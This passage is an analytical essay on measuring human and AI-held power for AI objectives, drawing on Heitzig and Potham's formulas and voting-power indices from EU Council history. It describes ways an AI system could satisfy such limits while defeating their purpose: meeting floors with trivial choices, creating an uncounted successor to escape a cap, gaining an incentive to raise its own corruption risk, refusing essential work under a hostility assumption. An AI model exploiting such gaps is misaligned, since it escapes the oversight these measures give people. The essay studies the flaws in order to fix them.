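In an appendix to the 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham use aggregate human power as a limit instead of a goal. The AI system would assist whomever it currently serves, and could choose only actions that don't reduce aggregate human power in the long run. With the signs reversed, an action is permissible if

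E[2^(−L(s′))] ≤ 2^(−ηP) / (1 − γ),

where s′ is the state that follows the action and P is today's aggregate power. The left side is the total disempowerment the system expects from then on. The right side is what the total would be if aggregate power stayed at today's level forever.

In the unequal building, with ξ, η and ρ equal to 1 and a discount factor γ of 0.99, the right side of the condition is 31.6. The condition therefore allows staying in the middle state permanently, which gives 30, but forbids the levelled state, which gives 150.

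Because the condition concerns an expected total, it permits some bad moments and some risks. The AI system could lock Cleo in one room for two steps on the way to the middle state. It could also take an action that leads to the middle state but has a 1.3% chance of leaving everyone in the levelled state for good.

The limit also moves with P. If a power cut puts everyone in the levelled state, the right side rises to 150, and the AI system may leave them there even if it could reopen the rooms. Heitzig and Potham mention an alternative rule, that long-term power must never fall below its initial value, but warn that this could be impossible to satisfy. If nobody can repair the damage, every action breaks the rule, and the designer would need a fallback, such as choosing the action that comes closest to satisfying it.

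Another drawback of a fixed limit is that any improvement creates room for losses elsewhere. Suppose P must stay at or above 1.66, its value in the unequal state. While P is exactly 1.66, the limit forbids all levelling down, because levelling down always lowers P. But if Cleo gains a fifth room, P rises, and the AI system could then cut Ben from 16 rooms to 9 even if no one gained from it.

### What a limit on P guarantees each person

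A limit on P at every moment does give each person a minimum. The sum inside P's logarithm equals 2^(−P), and no single person's term can be larger than the sum. This means that 2^(−ξI) ≤ 2^(−P) for every person, and therefore

I ≥ P/ξ.

In the building, with ξ = 1, keeping P at 1.66 or more guarantees everyone at least 1.66 bits, or 3.16 effective options. If every option is a room that people can reach with certainty, everyone has at least 4 rooms. This limit on P also excludes every equal state with fewer than 10 rooms each. It protects Ada much less, since she could fall to 132 rooms if Ben gained one.

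The guarantee gets weaker as the population grows. If eight billion people have 20 bits each and ξ is 1, P is 20 − log₂(8 billion), or about −12.9. Nobody can have less than 0 bits, so a guarantee of −12.9 bits protects no one. If most people rose from 20 bits to 21, about 3,800 others could lose every choice without P falling.

The limit still prevents a general decline. If everyone has the same power, each person must have at least 20 bits to keep P from falling below −12.9. By contrast, an individual floor of 3 bits protects each person from falling below that level but would allow all eight billion to fall to it.

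A larger ξ restores the individual guarantee. When everyone starts at 20 bits, P/ξ is 20 − 32.9/ξ, which is positive when ξ exceeds about 1.64. But a larger ξ also makes P depend more on the weakest person, so one very weak person can lower the limit for the whole population. The last column of the table shows this for a population in which one person starts with 1 bit and everyone else with 20. In both cases, the designer sets the limit at the starting value of P.

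| ξ | Minimum for each person if all start at 20 bits | Lowest equal level allowed if one person starts at 1 bit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 20.0 bits |
| 2 | 3.6 bits | 17.4 bits |
| 4 | 11.8 bits | 9.2 bits |
| 8 | 15.9 bits | 5.1 bits |
| 33 | 19.0 bits | 2.0 bits |

At ξ = 33, the aggregate limit would allow the AI system to reduce eight billion people from about a million options each to four, as long as the weakest person rose from two options to four. A designer who wants to protect both the population as a whole and each individual would do better to keep ξ low in the aggregate limit and add a separate floor for individuals.

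### Meeting a floor with trivial choices

All of these guarantees are measured in bits, and bits can come from choices that hardly matter. If every combination of light settings counts as a separate goal, a prisoner with 20 working light switches has 20 bits of power. An AI system could then meet a floor of 20 bits without unlocking the cell.

Heitzig and Potham suggest a version of the measure in which every possible state of the world is a goal, to avoid the distortion a badly chosen list of goals would cause. But each combination of light settings is also a state of the world, so the prisoner could still have 20 bits.

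Separate floors for different parts of life, such as freedom of movement, health, work and political participation, would help more than a single floor, under which extra light switches can make up for a locked door. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum's list of ten central capabilities, which includes bodily health and practical reason, is a possible starting point.

This brings back the problem of absolute priority. Knight notes that when each capability has its own threshold, the smallest shortfall in any one can justify giving up huge benefits elsewhere, so conflicts become more common. Separate floors also require someone to decide which choices matter, and the AI system has to be able to identify those choices using its model. Heitzig and Potham designed their measure to depend as little as possible on such judgments, and point out that lists of fundamental capabilities are hard to compile.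 A floor that reliably protects people from a life of trivial choices would have to rely more on judgments about which choices matter.

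## Counting the power that AI systems hold

Floors and absolute terms can guarantee people some power, but they do not measure how much an AI system controls. Voting theory has an exact version of this problem, because a voting rule specifies what each voter can change.

### Five voters and an AI veto

Suppose five people vote yes or no on a proposal. A voter is decisive if switching that one vote would change the result. The absolute Banzhaf measure is the probability that a voter is decisive when each of the others votes by tossing a fair coin. It is also called the Penrose measure, after Lionel Penrose, who proposed it in 1946. Under majority rule, a voter is decisive when the other four split two against two. This happens in 6 of 16 cases, so each voter has a power of 0.375. Under unanimity, a voter is decisive only when the other four all vote yes, so each has a power of 1/16, or 0.0625.

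The normalised Banzhaf index divides each voter's power by the total for all voters. It is 0.2 per person under both rules, although unanimity leaves everyone with a sixth of the power they have under majority rule. Felsenthal and Machover, in *Enlargement of the EU and Weighted Voting in its Council of Ministers*, warn that this index should be used only to compare voters under the same rule. When Spain and Portugal joined what is now the European Union in 1986, Ireland's index in the Council of Ministers rose, but its absolute power fell. Every older member lost power, and Ireland lost less than most.

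The sociologist James Coleman proposed measuring a whole group's power to act by the fraction of all possible combinations of votes in which a proposal passes. For five people, this is 0.5 under majority rule and 1/32, or about 0.03, under unanimity.

If an AI system can veto the majority's decisions, a person is decisive only when the other four people split evenly and the AI system approves, so each person's power falls to 0.375 × 0.5 = 0.1875. The AI system is decisive whenever a majority of the people vote yes, so its power is 0.5.

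| Rule | Each person's power | Share among the five people | AI system's power | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.375 | 0.2 | None | 0.5 |
| Unanimity | 0.0625 | 0.2 | None | 0.03 |
| Majority with an AI veto | 0.1875 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| The AI system decides alone | 0 | Undefined | 1 | 0.5 |

The veto halves each person's power, but the shares among the people stay equal. If we also count the AI system, each person's share is 0.13 and the AI system's is 0.35. The power to act can't replace this comparison, because it is as high when the AI system decides everything as it is under majority rule.

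Two more of Coleman's measures, which Leech (2002) argues in *The Use of Coleman's Power Indices* that researchers have neglected, show what kind of power people lose. The power to prevent action is the chance that a voter could have stopped a proposal that passed, and the power to initiate action is the chance that a voter could have rescued one that failed. Under majority rule, both are 0.375. With the AI veto, each person's power to prevent action is still 0.375, but their power to initiate it drops to 0.125. Under unanimity, everyone can block any proposal but has almost no power to initiate action. Leech gives a real example of a veto from the International Monetary Fund, where the United States can block certain important decisions but can't pass them alone.

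The figure of 0.1875 assumes that the AI system is equally likely to approve or veto. If it were certain to approve whatever the majority wanted, each person would be decisive with probability 0.375, as if there were no veto. The AI system's own power would still be 0.5, because that depends only on how the people vote, so it is a good measure of control that the AI system has but doesn't use. By contrast, individual power in Heitzig and Potham's formula depends on a forecast of what the AI system will do, so a veto that the system never expects to use doesn't reduce individual power.

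Felsenthal and Machover defend ignoring forecasts of voters' preferences when designing a constitution, since nobody has reliable information about what the voters will want years later. The same reasoning seems sensible for AI systems that people will retrain or replace. But the measure also ignores persuasion and alliances, which makes it less realistic.

### The European Union as a real case

The European Commission has long had a veto like the AI system's. Under the usual procedure, the European Union's Council of Ministers votes only on proposals that the Commission has approved. Felsenthal and Machover treat the Commission as an "additional blocker" and point out that it doesn't affect the relative power of the member states. Relative power is enough for comparing Germany with Luxembourg, but measuring how much the member states control also requires counting the Commission.

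The EU has also adopted voting rules that spread influence more evenly but made decisions much harder to reach. In *The Treaty of Nice and Qualified Majority Voting*, Felsenthal and Machover (2001) analysed the treaty's voting rules for an enlargement from 15 members to 27. They found that the main version would give citizens of different countries somewhat more equal indirect influence than the existing rule did. But it required about 75% of the weighted votes, which lowered the Council's power to act from 0.078 to 0.017. This lengthened the odds against a random proposal passing from about 12 to 1 to almost 60 to 1. The treaty also contained a version with a slightly lower threshold, but the Council's power to act under it was still only 0.020.

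Fairness didn't require this, because Felsenthal and Machover's own benchmark for 27 members, with a threshold of 60%, was almost perfectly equitable and would have given every member several times as much power. Its power to act was about 0.198. Felsenthal and Machover stress that real proposals aren't random, because the Commission negotiates before making one. The figures therefore measure how hard agreement is to reach and don't predict how many proposals will fail. While the Nice rules were in force, Lane and Maeland concluded in *Institutional Change within a Turbulent Political Environment* that replacing them with the Treaty of Lisbon's rules would increase the Council's capacity to make decisions.

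### Adding the AI system to the count

Heitzig and Potham want AI systems to manage the balance of power between humans and AI, and they mention this balance as one reason for calculating P, their aggregate of human power, at every moment. But P has no term for the power that AI systems hold. The simplest way to add one, treating the AI system as one more person, has the wrong effect.

In the unequal state, Ada, Ben and Cleo can reach 256, 16 and 4 rooms. With ξ = 1, their terms add up to 0.316, and a smaller sum means a higher P. Counting an AI system with 0 bits of power would add a term of 1. If the system then gave itself a single yes-or-no choice, its term would fall by 0.5, while giving all three people unlimited power would lower the sum by only 0.316. Halving Cleo's rooms to get that choice would still raise P, because it would add only 0.25 to the sum.

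P rewards power for everyone it counts and gives the most weight to the weakest. If P counted the AI system pursuing it, a weak system would therefore become the main beneficiary of its own objective. Counting a strong system would barely change P, because the term for a system with 20 bits of power is about a millionth.

### Subtracting AI-held power

A designer could instead subtract a penalty:

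score = P − μ × AI-held power in bits.

Suppose each of three people can reach 2 rooms without help, and the AI system opens 8 more for each person on request. The system can open or keep locked each of 24 doors, so it has 24 bits of power. With its help, everyone can reach 10 rooms and P is 1.74. If it gave up the doors and left them locked, everyone would be in the levelled state and P would be −0.58. The AI system would gain by giving up the doors if μ were more than 2.32/24, or about 0.1.

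P alone never ranks a state higher when everyone has lost power. With the penalty on the AI system's power, such a state ranks higher if the system has also lost enough power. A penalty meant to prevent a transfer of control to AI could therefore cause equal disempowerment by making the system useless.

If the AI system could give people the keys, the penalty would work as intended. People would keep their 10 rooms, the AI system would have no control over the doors, and the score would be the full 1.74. The penalty causes problems when only an AI system can do the task. For example, the robot that opened boxes of switches gained 7 switches that it alone could read for every 3 it handed over. If it couldn't discard those 7, it would stop opening boxes once μ passed 3/7.

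### The human share and a cap

Another option is to maximise the human share of all power, or to forbid the AI system to reduce that share. Suppose the humans have 14 bits in total and the AI system also has 14, so the human share is 50%. If the AI system puts all three people in the levelled state, where they have 3 bits in total, and cuts its own power to 3 bits, the share is still 50%. Like the Gini index and the normalised Banzhaf index, the share is a relative measure, so it doesn't show a general decline in power.

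The share also depends heavily on the unit. If a person has 30 bits of power and a robot has 70, the person has 30% of the bits but only about one trillionth of the options. Neither figure is obviously the right one. A rule that humans must keep at least a quarter of all power would be easy to satisfy if power were measured in bits, but practically impossible if it were measured in options.

A cap on AI-held power avoids this problem, because the AI system only has to keep its own power below a fixed level, but somebody has to choose that level. In the building, a cap of 12 bits would let the AI system operate only 12 of the 24 doors, so everyone could reach 6 rooms instead of 10. A cap of 24 bits would let it operate all 24 doors to help people, but would also let it take over 24 doors that people were already using without it.

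The cap also needs a measure that reflects what is at stake, which bits don't. A switch that cuts off a city's electricity is one yes-or-no choice, or 1 bit, while 24 light switches are 24 bits. The AI veto is also one yes-or-no choice per proposal, yet it halves each voter's power. The Banzhaf measure would reflect the veto's effect, but it works only where there is a formal rule for combining decisions. Trivial choices can satisfy a floor for human power because the measure gives them too much credit. With a cap, the measure can also give too little weight to a dangerous choice.

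### Assuming that the AI system might fail

A different approach measures what people could still do if the AI system stopped working or turned against them, rather than the power the AI system holds. An appendix to the 2026 paper by Heitzig and Potham describes two ways to build this into the calculation.

In the simpler one, the designer changes the AI system's model of the world to include an imaginary chance, at each step, that the system will stop acting, temporarily or permanently.

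Suppose the AI system can either open 10 rooms for Cleo on request or give her permanent keys to 4 rooms, but can't do both. Without help or keys she is confined to one room. If she is the only person counted, ξ, η and ρ are all 1, and the discount factor is 0.99, the keys lead to a total disempowerment of 25 over the whole future. Help on request leads to 10 if the system never fails, so it keeps control of the doors. If it assumes a probability δ of failing permanently at each step, the total for help on request becomes

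100 − 0.9/(0.01 + 0.99δ).

This is more than 25 once δ exceeds about 0.2%, and the system then gives Cleo the keys. Heitzig and Potham call for a rate higher than 1 minus the discount factor, which here means more than 1% per step. At 1%, unlimited rooms on request would score about the same as permanent keys to only two rooms.

Neither of Heitzig and Potham's papers estimates how much less useful this makes the AI system. In the example, Cleo loses 6 rooms for as long as the system works. If the real risk of failure were one in a million per step, she would be giving up those rooms for protection she'd probably never need. She would lose much less if the system could give her the keys and also open the other rooms on request.

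### Assuming that it might turn hostile

The second method adds a small risk that the AI system becomes permanently corrupt, after which it tries to minimise human power. This takes account of dangers that don't involve dependence. Compare three arrangements in which everyone can normally reach 10 rooms:

| Arrangement | Rooms each if the AI system helps | If it stops acting | If it turns hostile |
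|---|---|---|---|
| It opens the doors on request | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| People have keys, but it can change the locks | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| People have keys, and it can't change the locks | 10 | 10 | 10 |

P is the same for all three arrangements if the AI system expects to go on helping. The risk of failure worsens the first arrangement's score, and the risk of hostility worsens the second's. So this method counts AI-held power, but only the power that the system could use against people. A new wing that only the system can enter would matter only if the system could deprive people of something by moving it there.

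An off switch also becomes more valuable. In the earlier example of pause and destroy buttons, a button was worth only one extra option. But if the robot might turn hostile, a button it can't disable could save most of a person's power.

Heitzig and Potham model hostility by reversing signs. Once the system is corrupt, P counts negatively, so it plans to lower human power. They also reverse the sign of long-term power, L, at the moment of corruption, so that the uncorrupted system still treats the later harm as bad.

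Taken literally, the 2026 version of this makes the hedge far too weak. L is minus the logarithm of total disempowerment, so reversing its sign turns multiplication into division. With a discount factor of 0.99, a future in which P stays constant counts as about 100 moments of disempowerment. If the system becomes corrupt and P stays the same, the reversed L counts that future as a hundredth of a moment, about one ten-thousandth of its proper weight. If the system could influence its own risk of corruption, it might even have a reason to raise it. The 2025 version avoids this error by reversing the sign of a sum instead of a logarithm, and the same change would fix the later version.

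With the error repaired, the method could have serious drawbacks. A system that performs surgery or runs an electricity grid needs powers that would be dangerous if it turned hostile, so a large assumed risk of hostility could make it refuse the work. The system must also calculate what a hostile version of itself would do, which amounts to a plan for disempowering people, and designers would have good reason not to want that plan stored anywhere. The 2026 method works only with ρ = 1, so designers couldn't adjust how strongly the system avoids uncertainty.

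### Expecting the worst permitted action

Heitzig and Potham's 2025 paper also makes a milder worst-case assumption in its model of how people behave. The robot assumes that a person expects it to take whichever action is worst for that person's goal, unless it has committed not to. Heitzig and Potham say they chose this assumption "not for realism" but to make the robot commit itself.

In their example, a person wants either task A or task B done and can press one of two buttons. If the robot has committed to do A for the first button and B for the second, a rational person can get either result and has 2 effective options. If the robot does one task without asking, the person has 1. If the robot secretly plans to respond correctly to the buttons but makes no commitment, the person expects both buttons to fail, presses one at random and gets the right task half the time, which gives 2 ×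 ¼ = ½ of an effective option.

The incentive to make commitments can be very strong. Suppose the robot opens any of 256 rooms for Ada on request. If it has promised to do so, she has 8 bits of power. If it hasn't, she chooses her requests at random in the model, so each room has a capability of 1/256 and she has −8 bits. The 2026 version gives no such incentive if she already expects the doors to open.

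If the robot can't make commitments, it does better by carrying out task A immediately than by waiting for the person to press a button. A real person who had used the buttons before would probably know what each one did and would have been better off with the choice. Commitments can also turn out badly in unforeseen situations.

The worst case affects the 2025 score only indirectly, by changing what the person is likely to do. The robot then calculates the person's power from what the robot actually plans to do. A designer could go further and count only what people could attain no matter what the AI system did within its commitments. Help would then count only if the system had committed to provide it. This would protect people well against broken promises, but it would give the system no reason to help in an emergency that its promises didn't cover.

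### Whose power an obedient AI system represents

All of these methods require a way to distinguish human power from power held by AI systems. An AI system's control over the doors seems to be part of Ada's power if the system always does what she tells it, but most of that control is the system's own if it follows her instructions only when it agrees with them.

Coleman studied a similar problem with trade unions, firms and other organisations. Leech explains that in Coleman's model, a member's power through an organisation is the member's power inside it multiplied by the organisation's power in society. Suppose a company's three directors decide by majority how the AI system with the veto votes, and none of them is among the five ordinary voters. Each director is decisive on the board with probability 0.5, and the AI system is decisive with probability 0.5, so each director has a power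 of 0.25, compared with 0.1875 for each ordinary voter. The directors now hold the power of the veto, and a table that listed the 0.5 under "AI" would hide this.

The product works only if the AI system obeys the board. If it followed the board's decision half the time and otherwise voted at random, each director's power would be 0.125, and nobody would control the rest. Companies and governments may not know how reliably their AI systems obey, particularly in new situations.

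Adding the AI system's 0.5 to the directors' power would count the same control twice. The three directors' figures already add up to 0.75, more than the AI system's power, because different directors can be decisive in the same vote. Felsenthal and Machover give a real example of why a group's voting power isn't the sum of its members' powers. Under the EU rules of 1973, the separate powers of Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg summed to 0.2459, but their joint power would have been 0.2031 if they had agreed always to vote together.

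Power that a person exercises through an AI system can be counted twice. If Ada has a password that makes the system open any of 256 rooms, she has 8 bits of power, and a designer who looked only at the system might give it 8 bits too. Humans would then seem to hold half the power, when in fact either Ada controls the rooms through the system or the system can refuse her. It would be safer to calculate her power twice, once assuming that the system obeys her and once assuming that it doesn't, and report both results.

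Formal positions can also be a poor measure of power. From 1958 to 1972, Luxembourg had 1 of the 17 weighted votes in the Council but could never change the result, because of how the other countries' votes added up. Similarly, one of the indicators that Kulveit and colleagues proposed is the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. That fraction wouldn't by itself show whether managers could overturn those decisions, or whether AI systems could block the ones that managers still make.

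### Several AI systems

Suppose three of the five voters are AI systems and two are people. If all five vote independently under majority rule, each has a power of 0.375. If the three AI systems are copies that always vote alike, they decide every vote and the two people have no power. The formal rule is the same in both cases. A limit of, say, 0.5 on the power of any one AI system would prevent the second case only if the designer counted the three copies as one system.

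Copies of the same model are likely to agree often, and systems with different origins could cooperate. Heitzig and Potham's approach would encourage such cooperation for harmless reasons. In the supplement to their 2025 paper, they discuss two robots that each serve a separate group of people and share the aim of increasing human power. When their actions affect both groups, the robots should ideally choose a joint policy, as a single system would. This makes sense for helping people, but it means a measure of AI-held power should usually treat the robots as a single system too.

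The same issue affects the assumed risk of failure. Suppose Cleo can ask either of two AI systems to open her doors, and each has a 1% chance of failing today. If they fail independently, the chance of losing both is 0.01%, and her dependence on AI looks minor. If the same faulty update would disable both, the chance of losing both is 1%. Assuming that all the AI systems could fail together is the cautious choice, but it sacrifices more usefulness, because people then need a backup that involves no AI.

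### Successors outside the count

A cap or penalty applies to a list of AI systems, and a system on the list could create another that isn't on it. In the building, the system could give control of the 24 doors to a new program. The first system's power would fall to zero and the penalty would disappear, but people would have no more control than before. The new program might do exactly what the first system would have done.

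Attainable utility preservation is a method for limiting an AI system's side effects. It penalises actions that change how well the system could pursue various goals, which discourages the system from gaining power. Critics have pointed out that the system might build a successor or helper to act for it while its own measured abilities stay about the same. The same objection applies to any rule that limits only the power of a particular system.

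Counting everything the system creates would help, but it isn't always clear what the system has created. It might improve a program that people had already written, or persuade a company to build a new one. Its designers may also replace it with a newer model, which nobody would normally call an attempt to avoid a cap.

Measures that start with people are less vulnerable to this. If a new program locks Cleo's doors, she loses access to those rooms whether or not anyone counted the program as AI. The assumption of failure or hostility can also cover every automated system Cleo depends on, not just the one making the calculation. But the model still has to predict what the new program could do to her, and a system that doesn't recognise its successor as a risk would leave that successor out of the calculation.
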